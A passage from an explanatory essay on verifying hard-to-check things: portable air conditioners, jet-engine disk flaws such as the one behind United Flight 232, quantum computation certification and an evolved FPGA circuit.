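More recent laboratory reviews by RTINGS, a company that buys and tests products, are mixed. Its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* found that this two-hose unit cooled about as well as single-hose rivals, including a Black+Decker model, and was not much more efficient. The *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review*, updated in November 2026, nevertheless says that the single hose makes the unit more compact but harms its performance and efficiency.

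Other parts can matter more than the hoses. The *Hisense HAP0824TWD Air Conditioner Review* attributes that two-hose unit's advantage over another Hisense model largely to its inverter compressor, which can slow down instead of repeatedly switching off and on. A shopper comparing two finished products can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the second hose. Wentworth avoided this problem by using cardboard to change only the hose, though his thermometers couldn't measure the effect precisely.

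### From one product to most products

Two well-informed people agreed on the basic physics, wrote down their predictions and had a machine to test, but still disagreed afterwards about the size of the effect. The two-chamber test was much more decisive, but it requires a laboratory that few shoppers could use. A shopper can check in seconds whether a portable air conditioner blows cold air, but checking how well it cools a room on a hot day is much harder.

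This supports Wentworth's claim that buyers can miss an important weakness, but it is much weaker evidence that most products have one. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the example, so being right about it would prove little, though being wrong would count against him. He also argued that such products can't be very rare, or he wouldn't have found one. But even if only 1% of products had such a fault, someone who considered 299 of them would have a 95% chance of coming across at least one.

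A random sample would be far more informative. If most household goods have a serious fault that is cheap to fix, the chance that none of ten chosen at random would have one is less than 1 in 1,024. Wentworth agrees that his claim is testable but says testing it would take a great deal of work, because someone would have to investigate each product in depth. They would also have to decide whether informed buyers would pay for the improvement, which nobody has settled even for the second hose.

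## Jet-engine disks whose strength cannot be tested without breaking them

An airline needs to know how many flights the spinning disks inside a jet engine will survive, but the only direct way to find out is to load a disk again and again until it breaks. The owner of an air conditioner, by contrast, can test it by running it through a hot afternoon and still use it the next day.

Metal that easily bears a load once can fail after bearing it thousands of times, because each load opens a tiny crack a little further. Engineers call this fatigue. When a jet engine speeds up for take-off, its blades pull outward on the disk that holds them, and the pull relaxes after landing. Each flight therefore counts as one cycle, and a disk's fatigue life is the number of cycles it lasts.

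Testing other disks of the same design to destruction reveals little about rare flaws. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would have to run 3,000 disks to the end of their service lives without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 breaks early. Manufacturers instead calculate how long a sound disk should last, then search each finished disk for flaws, some of which are close to the limit of what instruments can detect.

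### A flaw in one part in 50 million

On 19 July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst over Iowa. The damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the other two engines. The aircraft, a DC-10, crashed while trying to land at Sioux City. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and another died a month later.

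*United Airlines Flight 232* (NTSB, 1990), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the failure to the making of the titanium in 1971. Nitrogen got into the molten metal and left a hard, brittle spot that ended up on the surface of the disk's central hole, where the stress is high. The cavity at the centre of this spot was 1.4 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres deep. The disk was 81 centimetres across and weighed 168 kilograms, so the cavity took up about one part in 50 million of its volume.

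A crack started there very early in the disk's life and grew with each flight. The disk burst after 15,503 cycles, although its official limit was 18,000. The manufacturer, General Electric (GE), had calculated that a flawless disk would last at least 54,000 cycles before a crack started, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had allowed a third of that. Shortly before the accident, GE had applied to raise the limit to 20,000.

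The threefold margin offered little protection against a flaw, because a disk with a brittle spot skips the crack-free period that makes up most of a sound disk's life. Once a crack forms, it grows to failure fairly quickly.

Several companies had checked the metal before the disk entered service, but none of their checks caught the flaw.

| Check during manufacture | What it can reveal | Probable reason it missed the flaw |
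|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic scans of the raw metal and the rough disk | Cracks and hollows that reflect sound | Brittle metal still filled the cavity |
| Breaking a ring cut from the same forging | Weakness in the metal of the ring | The flaw was in the disk, not the ring |
| Acid etching of the rough disk | Unusual metal at the surface | The flaw was still below the surface, or looked acceptable |
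| Dye inspection of the finished disk | Cracks open to the surface | The fatigue crack had not started |

The NTSB concluded that etching the finished disk would have revealed the flaw. GE etched its disks at an earlier stage, partly because it worried that the acid would remove too much of the final surface. Other major engine makers had etched finished disks for years.

### Six inspections in service

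Inspectors examined the disk six more times between 1972 and 1988. They spread a thin fluorescent oil over the metal, let it seep into any cracks, and wiped off the excess. A powder then drew out the remaining oil, so that any crack would show as a bright line under ultraviolet light.

The last of these inspections took place 760 flights before the accident. The crack was then about 12 millimetres long, judging by a discoloured patch on the broken surface and by GE's calculation of how fast it grew. United calculated a smaller size, but the NTSB thought United's inputs were unrealistic. Investigators found chemicals from the inspection fluid on the crack's surface, so the oil had evidently got in, although United suggested that the crack might have been squeezed too tightly shut. Someone still had to notice the oil's glow to find the crack.

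The NTSB gave possible reasons why nobody did. The disk hung from a covered cable that passed through its central hole. The cable hid part of the surface, so the inspector had to jerk the disk upward to turn it. Loose powder could have fallen from the cable and covered the crack. Cracks were rare in that part of the disk, so the inspector may have given it only a quick look.

The crack was probably large enough to find at several of the earlier inspections too. If three inspections each had an independent 90% chance of finding it, all three would miss it in only one of 1,000 cases. The misses may therefore have had a common cause, such as the cable or the expectation that the hole would be clean. The NTSB also thought the unusual metal around the flaw might have made the crack harder to see when it was smaller.

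### Two disks with one serial number

Flaws of this kind come from the molten metal, so other disks from the same ingot were suspect. According to the records, the ingot had produced eight disks. GE recalled the six still in service and found a similar brittle spot in one.

But the records were unreliable. GE once had two disks with the same serial number, including the one that burst. It rejected the other in 1971 because of a suspicious ultrasonic echo. An outside laboratory confirmed the echo, but GE found no flaw when it cut the disk up.

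GE's list also linked that serial number to two batches of titanium. One had been melted twice in a vacuum, as the rules required. The other had been remelted in argon, a method the FAA had ruled out for new critical rotating parts after another company's disk broke during a take-off in Rome in 1970.

Investigators tried to settle the question by analysing the metal. Four companies involved in making the disks tested coded samples from seven of them, and the trace elements suggested that the disks fell into at least two groups. One titanium supplier and GE concluded that some of the disks, including the one that burst, did not come from that supplier. The other supplier thought all seven could have come from a single batch. The company that forged the disks thought the data were insufficient to explain the differences. The NTSB could not determine where the metal came from and found only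 limited, uncorroborated evidence for the argon batch.

For the recall, the FAA had used serial numbers to decide which disks airlines had to inspect or remove. If the numbers were wrong, a disk from the bad batch could still be flying.

### Pratt & Whitney's powder

Pratt & Whitney, another engine maker, forms some of its disks by consolidating nickel alloy powder into solid metal. This helps keep the composition even, but a foreign particle in the powder can start a crack. One bad batch can also affect many parts.

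In March 2020, a turbine disk burst on an Airbus A321 and threw debris through the engine's outer cover. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2023) explains that Pratt & Whitney traced the failure to a material flaw caused by manufacturing deficiencies. The FAA ordered airlines to remove certain disks within days. In 2021 and 2022, it issued orders covering disks in a newer engine, the PW1100G, which powers many A320neo aircraft.

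These orders covered turbine disks. In December 2022, a compressor rotor broke in one of the newer engines, and the crew aborted the take-off. Pratt & Whitney then reviewed its production records and parts that had been returned to it, revised its analysis, and found that some turbine disks could fail much earlier than it had thought. In August 2023, the FAA gave airlines 30 days to inspect those disks. In a later directive, the FAA (2024) singled out parts made from the same batch of powder as the disk that failed in 2020, because they were more likely to contain the flaw.

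The inspection sends ultrasound into the metal at an angle, which can reveal cracks that a straight beam could miss because it meets them edge-on. Aviation Week's *Revamped PW1100G Inspection Timing Could Ground 650 A320neos In Early 2024* reports that the first 137 engines due for removal contained parts that had never had Pratt & Whitney's more extensive inspection for foreign particles. The company now uses that inspection on new parts too.

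In September 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX (2023), announced a financial charge for the powder problem. It expected to remove 600 to 700 engines between 2023 and 2026, beyond those already due for maintenance, according to AirInsight. IndustryWeek's *RTX Engine Issue to Hit Profit by Up to $3.5 Billion* (2023) puts the expected loss of profit at up to $3.5 billion; the top figure is equivalent to $5 million or more per engine. Aviation Week's *RTX Removal Program To Address GTF Problems* estimates that each engine would be out of use for 250 to 300 days and that an average of 350 aircraft would be grounded from 2024 through 2026, a total of more than 1,000 years of lost aircraft time.

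The ultrasonic inspection accounts for very little of this. In a broader directive, the FAA (2024) estimated that the labour to inspect four types of part would cost $6,800 per engine, or $2.9 million for the 430 affected engines on US-registered aircraft. Replacing parts early would cost about $149 million, or 51 times as much, though the manufacturer's warranty might cover some of it.

Most of these parts had to be replaced even if the inspection found nothing. A clean result allowed only a limited number of further flights. Aviation News Online's *RTX counts the cost of P&W GTF manufacturing issue* gives inspection intervals of about 2,800 to 3,800 cycles and new life limits of about 5,000 to 7,000 cycles.

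A positive result did not prove that a disk was cracked either. The maintenance company Lufthansa Technik told the FAA that the inspection could not distinguish a crack from some other anomaly. The FAA therefore changed its wording to require airlines to replace a part after any "crack indication". In 2023 the FAA had estimated that inspecting one turbine disk cost $8,500 and replacing one cost $171,000. Each false alarm would therefore cost about as much as 20 inspections, though still much less than leaving a cracked disk in an aircraft.

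The FAA exempted parts from the extra inspections if their powder was produced before November 2015 or after September 2021. It relied on manufacturing records for those dates, which is safe only if the records are better than GE's were in 1971.

Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney Sees Surging Aftermarket Drive Up Profits* reports that sales of parts and services raised the company's operating profit by 50% in the second quarter of 2026, the last year of the removal plan. The increase does not indicate how many aircraft are still waiting for engines.

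### Checking the process instead

Many industries make things they can't fully check afterwards. A hospital can't test whether a sealed bandage is sterile without opening the packet, and a builder can't measure the full strength of a weld without breaking it. If a company can't verify a product by later measurement, the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, a widely used international quality standard, requires it to validate the process that makes the product and to repeat the validation periodically.

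To validate a process, a company typically runs it under production conditions and breaks or cuts up enough of the output to show that the process works. It then fixes the settings, such as temperature and time. The process evidence for each later batch is a record of whether it stayed within those settings.

Titanium producers were already improving their process when the Flight 232 disk was made. The disk came from the last batch of twice-melted titanium that GE accepted for that engine model. A third melt can dissolve brittle spots that survive the first two, though dirt in the furnace can also add new ones. Triple melting reduced flaws but did not eliminate them. In 1983 a triple-melted disk in another engine burst after only 256 cycles.

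Flaws also became easier to find when GE reduced the width of the titanium billets for its disks from 16 inches to 10, which allowed a more sensitive ultrasonic scan. GE staff thought that forging a narrower billet might also open more cracks around any brittle spots. A cracked flaw is more dangerous in service, but it reflects more sound, so the manufacturer is more likely to reject the disk.

Relying on a validated process makes sense if later batches resemble the ones the company tested. In the powder problem, parts with an unrecognised weakness passed the usual tests during nearly six years of production. A new process is even riskier, because none of its parts have been in service long enough to show how they age.

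The records also have to be true. A customer who doubts the producer's honesty can have observers watch the work, as American guards did when the top of the Moscow embassy was rebuilt, but this protects against false records only if the observers know which steps matter.

### How large a crack can escape

An inspector who finds nothing has shown, at best, that a disk probably contains no crack above a certain size. Engineers describe this with a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a crack of each size. They prepare metal samples with known cracks, mix in some sound ones, and have inspectors examine them without knowing which are which. One common formula for the resulting curve is

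POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)ᵝ),

where a is the length of the crack, a₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a₅₀ is 2 millimetres and β is 4. Inspectors would then find 6% of 1-millimetre cracks and 94% of 4-millimetre cracks. They would miss a 12-millimetre crack, like the one in the Flight 232 disk, only once in about 1,300 inspections.

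Measuring the curve takes many samples. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, inspectors would have to find 29 cracks of one size without a miss just to show with 95% confidence that they find at least 90% of cracks that size. The test conditions also need to resemble those of real inspections. A curve measured with samples lying flat on a well-lit bench will not account for a cable that covers the crack. In 1990, according to the NTSB, an industry group was still considering proposals to collect detection statistics for the inspection methods then in use.

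Engineers can use the curve to decide how often to inspect. After the accident, the NTSB urged the FAA to adopt an approach called damage tolerance for critical engine parts. In this approach, engineers assume that even a new disk has a flaw just too small for the factory to detect, in the worst possible place. They calculate how quickly the flaw would grow and schedule inspections to catch it before the disk breaks.

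GE estimated that a crack extending 5 millimetres from the most highly stressed corner of its disk, about the smallest that one ultrasonic method could detect there, would grow to failure in roughly 650 flights. Inspecting every 500 flights ensures at least one chance to find it before then. A more sensitive method could detect a crack half that size, which would take about 1,500 flights to cause failure. But before the accident, mechanics took the fan apart only about every 2,500 flights on average. If they did so at regular intervals, about 40% of these smaller cracks would grow from that size to failure between inspections.

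Repeated inspection helps most when the checks fail for different reasons. GE later added an electrical test to the dye inspection. The test induces a current in the metal and detects how a crack disturbs it, so it doesn't depend on someone noticing the dye glow. The NTSB also recommended having a second person check critical parts.

### Photographing a part as it forms

Manufacturers who 3D-print metal can inspect the inside of a part while making it, which forging doesn't allow. In one common method, a printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the required shape with a laser, and repeats. At 40 micrometres per layer, a part 10 centimetres tall has 2,500 layers. A camera can photograph each layer before the next one covers it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed software called Peregrine that checks these photographs for flaws during the build.

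The photographs show how particular places in the part were made, which makes them more useful than a record of the furnace temperature. If a streak appears in layer 1,200, an inspector knows where to aim an X-ray or cut a sample. But the photographs don't show everything that affects fatigue life. The laser partly remelts earlier layers, which can close a gap that the camera recorded. Heating and cooling after a layer is photographed can also leave stresses or open cracks. Engineers therefore still have to cut up finished parts to learn which marks in the photographs correspond to real flaws, and repeat some of that work when they change the alloy or the printer.

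A customer who receives only the image files also has to trust that they show the delivered part, since a dishonest producer could send pictures of a better one. Harmless imperfections could serve as a fingerprint. If the photographs are sharp enough to record the random pattern of small pores that survive the build, the customer can X-ray a few places in the delivered part and check for the same pores. A match would tie the pictures to the part, but the customer would still need to know which flaws the camera can miss.

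## Quantum processors that are easier to run than to check

An inspector can scan an engine disk with ultrasound and return it to the aircraft unchanged, but measuring an unknown quantum state changes it and reveals very little about it. Working out what a quantum processor should have produced can also take an enormous amount of computation. In one experiment, a processor took about two seconds to produce each answer, and a group of supercomputers took more than a minute to check one.

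### What a measurement reveals

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Physicists describe its state with two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, and the original amplitudes are gone.

A state of n qubits has d = 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. Fifty qubits have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes, but measuring all fifty qubits gives only 50 bits. The checker can't copy the state before measuring it, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state. Instead, the checker has to ask the producer to make the state many times and assume that every copy is alike. As with the engine disks, nobody uses the copies that the checker tests.

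One way to check a quantum state is to reconstruct all of it from measurements on many copies. *Efficient quantum tomography* (O'Donnell and Wright, 2015) and *Sample-optimal tomography of quantum states* (Haah, Harrow and colleagues, 2015) showed that this takes roughly d²/ε² copies, where d is the state's dimension and ε is the largest error the checker will accept in the probability of any measurement result. The number of copies grows with d² because a real state may be noisy, and describing a noisy state takes about d² numbers. *Optimal lower bounds for quantum state tomography* (2025) proved that no method can do fundamentally better.

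A checker who already knows what the state should be needs fewer copies. *Quantum state certification* (Bădescu, 2017) gives a test that uses on the order of d/ε² copies to tell whether a state matches a known one or differs from it by at least ε. As with the warheads, confirming a match takes less information than writing a description. The table uses ε = 0.1, ignores constant factors, and assumes that the producer can make a million copies a second.

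| Task | Copies for 10 qubits | Time | Copies for 50 qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the state (d²/ε²) | 100 million | 105 seconds | 1.3 × 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |
| Test it against a known state (d/ε²) | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 years |

Even the figures for 10 qubits are optimistic. Wadhwa and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal Quantum State Testing Even with Limited Entanglement* that the standard test measures all the copies jointly. The checker would have to store 100,000 copies of a 10-qubit state, about a million qubits, and perform a single measurement on all of them. *A survey on the complexity of learning quantum states* (2023) gives a figure of about d³/ε² copies for reconstruction that measures one copy at a time. For 10 qubits, that would take 30 hours instead of 105 seconds.

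### Testing for a known pure state

These counts cover every state, including noisy ones. A pure state has no noise, so its amplitudes describe it completely, and testing for a known pure state can take very few copies.

A checker with a reliable quantum computer can test copies of a state by applying the reverse of the circuit that should have made them. A correct copy always returns to all zeros. Fidelity measures a copy's closeness to the intended state, from 0 to 1, and a copy with a fidelity of 0.9 returns to all zeros nine times in ten. By the 3/n rule, if 30 copies all return to zeros, the checker can be 95% confident that the fidelity is above about 0.9, whether the state has 10 qubits or 50. But the checker needs a trusted machine as capable as the one under test.

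Measuring qubits one at a time takes much simpler equipment. Huang, Preskill and Soleimanifar showed in *Certifying almost all quantum states with few single-qubit measurements* (2024) that such measurements are enough to certify nearly every pure state. Gupta, He and O'Donnell extended the result to every pure state in *Few Single-Qubit Measurements Suffice to Certify Any Quantum State* (2025). For n qubits, their method uses copies in proportion to n and measurements in proportion to n². Ignoring constant factors again, 50 qubits would need about 50 copies and 2,500 measurements, compared with 10¹⁷ copies.

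The method is adaptive, meaning that the checker uses the results for some qubits to decide how to measure the next. Gupta and colleagues proved that without adaptive measurements, checking some states would require exponentially many copies. *The Power of Two Bases* (2026) describes another single-qubit test that uses close to the smallest possible number of copies but can fail for a tiny fraction of states. These exceptions may matter because many states physicists care about, such as the lowest-energy states of materials, are not typical.

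All these tests depend on the target being pure, the copies being alike, and the checker's own measurements being trustworthy. The checker also has to calculate what a correct copy would do. If the state comes from a large random circuit, this calculation is the most demanding part of the check.

### Samples that take a supercomputer to score

In random circuit sampling, a quantum processor runs a circuit made of randomly chosen operations, called gates, and then measures every qubit. Each run returns one string of n bits, one for each qubit. The circuit makes some strings more likely than others, and the processor is supposed to return strings with the right probabilities.

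A returned string is not a certificate like a filled-in sudoku, because nothing about it shows that it came from the right circuit. Two perfect processors would almost certainly return different strings. The usual check is a score called the linear cross-entropy benchmark, or XEB:

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x) over the returned strings) − 1,

where p(x) is the probability that a perfect processor would return the string x. Guessing strings at random gives an average p(x) of 1/2ⁿ and so a score of about 0. A perfect processor returns likely strings more often, which doubles the average for a typical random circuit and gives a score of about 1.

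To find p(x), the checker has to simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer. A direct simulation updates all 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits at each step (Liu and Meng, 2026, *A Dichotomy for Exact Quantum Circuit Amplitudes*). At 16 bytes each, the amplitudes of 50 qubits fill 18,000 terabytes, and every extra qubit doubles this. Liu and Meng proved that for most sets of gates, calculating one amplitude exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic formula.

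Estimates of how long a classical computer would take are unreliable, because better methods can greatly reduce the work for particular circuits. In 2019 a 53-qubit Google processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that its makers estimated would take a classical computer 10,000 years. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe the later classical results in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer could do the task in two and a half days. Later methods cut the actual time to days on a small cluster of graphics processors, then to hours, then to minutes, and eventually beat the quantum processor on both speed and quality.

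Newer quantum processors have again moved ahead of classical supercomputers. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 61 qubits on a cloud-accessible processor to produce a million samples in 19 seconds. They estimate that this would take Frontier, a US supercomputer, more than a century.

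The running time of known practical methods grows exponentially, though nobody has proved that it must. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) gives a slightly subexponential method for a broad class of tensor networks, the linked small tables of numbers that the best simulators use to represent circuits. This result belongs to the same family as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

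When a circuit is too hard to simulate, experimenters score the processor on easier circuits and extrapolate. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* calls this a "proxy of a proxy", because errors may behave differently in the harder circuit. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that a dishonest operator could get good scores by simulating the small circuits on an ordinary computer, making a fake result on the large ones look credible.

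### Buying random numbers from a stranger

Certified randomness is a practical use of random circuit sampling. Suppose a lottery buys random bits from a company it doesn't trust. The company could send bits it computed from a formula and already knows, and they would pass every ordinary statistical test. The lottery has to check where the bits came from, which it can't do from the bits alone.

In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) used response time as evidence. They sent random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit processor made by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and asked for one string per circuit. An ordinary computer could in principle work out a good answer to each, but too slowly. So a good answer that arrived fast must have come from a quantum processor, whose measurement results are unpredictable.

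The processor returned 30,010 strings at an average of 2.154 seconds each, about 18 hours in total. The researchers picked 1,522 at random and scored them on several of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which together sustained 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Each string took about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations to check, or 82 seconds at that speed. Checking a string therefore took 38 times as long as producing it. The sample took the equivalent of 35 hours to check, and checking every string would have taken four weeks.

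The check still works because the server had to answer within 2.2 seconds on average, while the researchers could take as long as they liked afterwards. In 2.2 seconds, Frontier could simulate one of these circuits only to a fidelity of about 0.02. The server's strings scored 0.32, above the pass mark of 0.3. The server also had no way to predict which 5% of its answers the researchers would check.

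The researchers certified 71,313 bits of randomness, about 4% of the 1.7 million bits they received. The rest might be random too, but a cheating server could have simulated some of the circuits and still passed, so they counted only the randomness that even such a server would have had to supply.

They scored the same circuits that they used for the random bits, so the objection about extrapolating from small circuits doesn't apply to their score. Their assumption about cheating is weaker, because they considered only servers that answer each circuit either with a quantum processor or with the best known simulation methods. Simulation fidelity rises in proportion to computing effort, so a secret method 14 times as efficient would let Frontier pass without any quantum processor. Simulation methods improved so much after the 2019 experiment that a factor of 14 doesn't seem very large.

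### Answers that someone else can confirm

Some quantum computations have answers that are easy to check, such as the prime factors of a large semiprime, which a quantum computer could find by running Shor's algorithm. But factoring a number large enough to be impressive takes a much better processor than the ones used in the sampling experiments. In November 2026, an AI system proved a conjecture that rules out certain other quantum speedups, but Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it does not affect Shor's algorithm.

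Researchers have therefore looked for tasks that current processors can do and others can check. One option is to ask for an average instead of a sample. If the task is to predict how magnetic a material will be, every good processor should give the same number, so a second machine can confirm the first one's answer.

IBM and several partners used quantum processors to simulate a magnet driven by a regularly repeating force. Zhang (2026), in *IBM三项独立实验实现“量子优势”，计算结果可获验证*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says that they compared the quantum results with those of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Once the results matched, the researchers made the problem harder until Fugaku could no longer handle it. Beyond that point they checked the results by repeating the experiment on different hardware and with different amounts of noise, and the results stayed consistent.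 This consistency is useful evidence if the machines have different errors, but a shared error, for example in the software that corrects for noise, could produce the same wrong number on all of them.

Another option is to build the check into the circuit. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), by researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago, starts with a Clifford circuit, which can link many qubits and is still easy to simulate. The researchers added 12 qubits solely to detect errors, and discarded every run in which one of them signalled a fault. They could then measure the fidelity of the remaining runs directly, and it was 0.38.

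To make the circuit hard to simulate, the experimenters inserted 314 T gates, which are not Clifford gates, where they wouldn't disturb the error detection. From the first measurement, they could calculate with 95% confidence that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349, without simulating the circuit.

But the check made the task easier to imitate on classical hardware. Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum processor, and certified a fidelity of at least 0.908. They attributed their success to the placement of the T gates. The error detection covered the early part of the circuit so thoroughly that almost any T gate placed there would have disturbed the detection, and only one of the 314 was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. T gates near the end add little to the computation needed for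 simulation. They don't think every checkable circuit must have this weakness, and they describe what future designs would need in order to avoid it.

*Game On* (Swayne, September 2026) reports that Quantinuum demonstrated a game in which the advantage of quantum players grows exponentially with the game's size. A referee can still verify the result efficiently.

### A checker with a secret

A checker can also gain an advantage by hiding something in the task. According to Qiu and colleagues, some sampling schemes use circuits with a secret structure, and anyone who knows it can easily check the output. Someone broke the first of these schemes by working out the secret on an ordinary computer. A more reliable scheme would base the secret on a problem that cryptographers have studied for years.

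Earlier methods for checking any quantum computation run on a single device required the checker to have a small quantum computer. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, Urmila Mahadev (2018) showed that an ordinary computer is enough if the learning with errors problem (LWE) is hard for quantum computers.

In LWE, somebody picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes many equations of the form

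b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q).

Everyone can see b and the a's, but each equation contains its own small, hidden error e. School algebra would give the secret if there were no errors, but combining equations to eliminate the unknowns also adds up the errors until they obscure the answer.

Mahadev's protocol covers yes-or-no questions that a quantum computer can answer. The checker first translates the question into one about energy, so that a "yes" corresponds to a set of qubits having a state with low energy. The energy can be estimated by measuring each qubit in one of two ways. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) outlines the four messages that follow:

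1. The checker privately chooses one of the two measurements for each qubit, and sends the device keys that encode these choices. If LWE is hard, the device can't read the choices from the keys.
2. The device prepares the low-energy state, uses the keys to compute a mathematical function of it, and sends back the function's output. This output commits the device to a particular state.
3. The checker chooses at random between a test and a measurement.
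4. For a test, the device must return an input that gives the output it has already sent, which the checker can easily confirm. For a measurement, it returns results in scrambled form. The checker unscrambles them with secret information kept from the first step and uses them to estimate the energy.

The checker makes the random choice after the device has committed, just as the warhead inspector assigns detectors after the host has prepared them. A device that prepares only for the test can't control what the measurement will show. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) states the guarantee that if the true answer is "no", any efficient quantum device has only a negligible probability of convincing the checker of a "yes".

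The checker's work grows only polynomially with the size of the computation, while no known classical method can do every such computation in polynomial time. In random circuit sampling, by contrast, the checker needed the supercomputers. The device does the extra work here, because it has to evaluate the cryptographic function as well as answer the question.

### Whether the assumption still holds

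The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, and LWE came under attack soon afterwards. As of early December, the version of LWE that Mahadev uses has not been broken.

On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic published results on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who saw the results in advance, explains that the findings include a much faster quantum attack on some structured versions of LWE. In these versions, the numbers in the equations follow an algebraic pattern, which makes encryption more efficient. The attack would still take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the encryption standards now in use.

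Mahadev's protocol can use ordinary LWE, which lacks the pattern found in structured LWE. Anthropic found no improved attack on ordinary LWE, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using it. But a designer who switched to structured LWE to make the protocol more efficient would now be taking a larger risk.

The methods that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also lead to attacks on LWE. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives attacks that are slightly faster than exponential but far from practical. Mahadev's protocol only requires that no quantum algorithm solve LWE in polynomial time, so a small improvement on exponential time doesn't break it.

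On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that these weaknesses are separate from the lattice results.

None of this proves that LWE is hard. In April 2024, a researcher announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it that would have removed the protocol's guarantee. Two researchers independently found a bug within days, and the author withdrew the claim. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, said the announcement hadn't surprised him, because cryptographers had not analysed lattice systems nearly enough to be confident in them. If the owner of a quantum computer had secretly solved LWE, they could read the checker's choices from the keys and tailor false answers to them, and the checker would see nothing unusual in the messages.

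## Materials and circuits made by automated search

Engineers know which circuit a quantum processor is supposed to run, even when they can't calculate what it should output. An automated search can produce an object that nobody understands even that well. The search tries many candidates, scores each one and builds on the best, so it can reach a working result through steps no engineer planned. One search in 1996 produced a circuit that anyone could test in five seconds, but how it works still hasn't been fully explained. Another made dozens of powders in 17 days, and the researchers took more than two years to correct their account of what they had made.

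### A circuit found by trial and error

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't allow one. Each component reacted in less than five nanoseconds, and a single wave of the lower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible, according to *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997).

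He used an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Huang later chose for his messaging device. The circuit could occupy only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, in a ten-by-ten corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. A computer then ran the search:

1. It generated 50 random strings and loaded them into the chip one at a time.
2. It played each circuit ten half-second tones, five of each pitch in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two.
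3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones, mostly by combining high-scoring strings and flipping two or three bits in each.
4. It tested the new strings in the same way, and so on for 5,000 rounds.

None of the first 50 circuits could tell the tones apart. By about round 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Almost all the work of producing this circuit was checking. The search ran the five-second test about 250,000 times over two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. Someone who receives the finished circuit has to run the test only once.

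Finding out how the circuit worked was much harder. Thompson first removed every cell that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then looked for cells he could hold at a constant value without affecting the result. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connection that could influence the output. Holding one of these constant still badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

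In one corner of the circuit, holding any single cell constant made too little difference for Thompson's automatic test to detect, but the circuit was noticeably worse once he had done this to all the cells there. He had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch occasional errors.

Researchers later simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked. They concluded that the unconnected cells slightly changed the delays of signals passing beside them. They never identified how the circuit measures time. Comparing an image of the chip with its layout would not help, because every part is where the layout shows it.

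The five-second test also showed little about how robust the circuit was. The circuit worked perfectly between about 26 and 36°C, the temperature range during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model. The search had favored any design that scored better, including designs that relied on quirks of the silicon they ran on.

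Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped this would produce circuits that worked on any chip of that type, but noted that the tests couldn't cover every combination of conditions.

### How X-rays identify a powder

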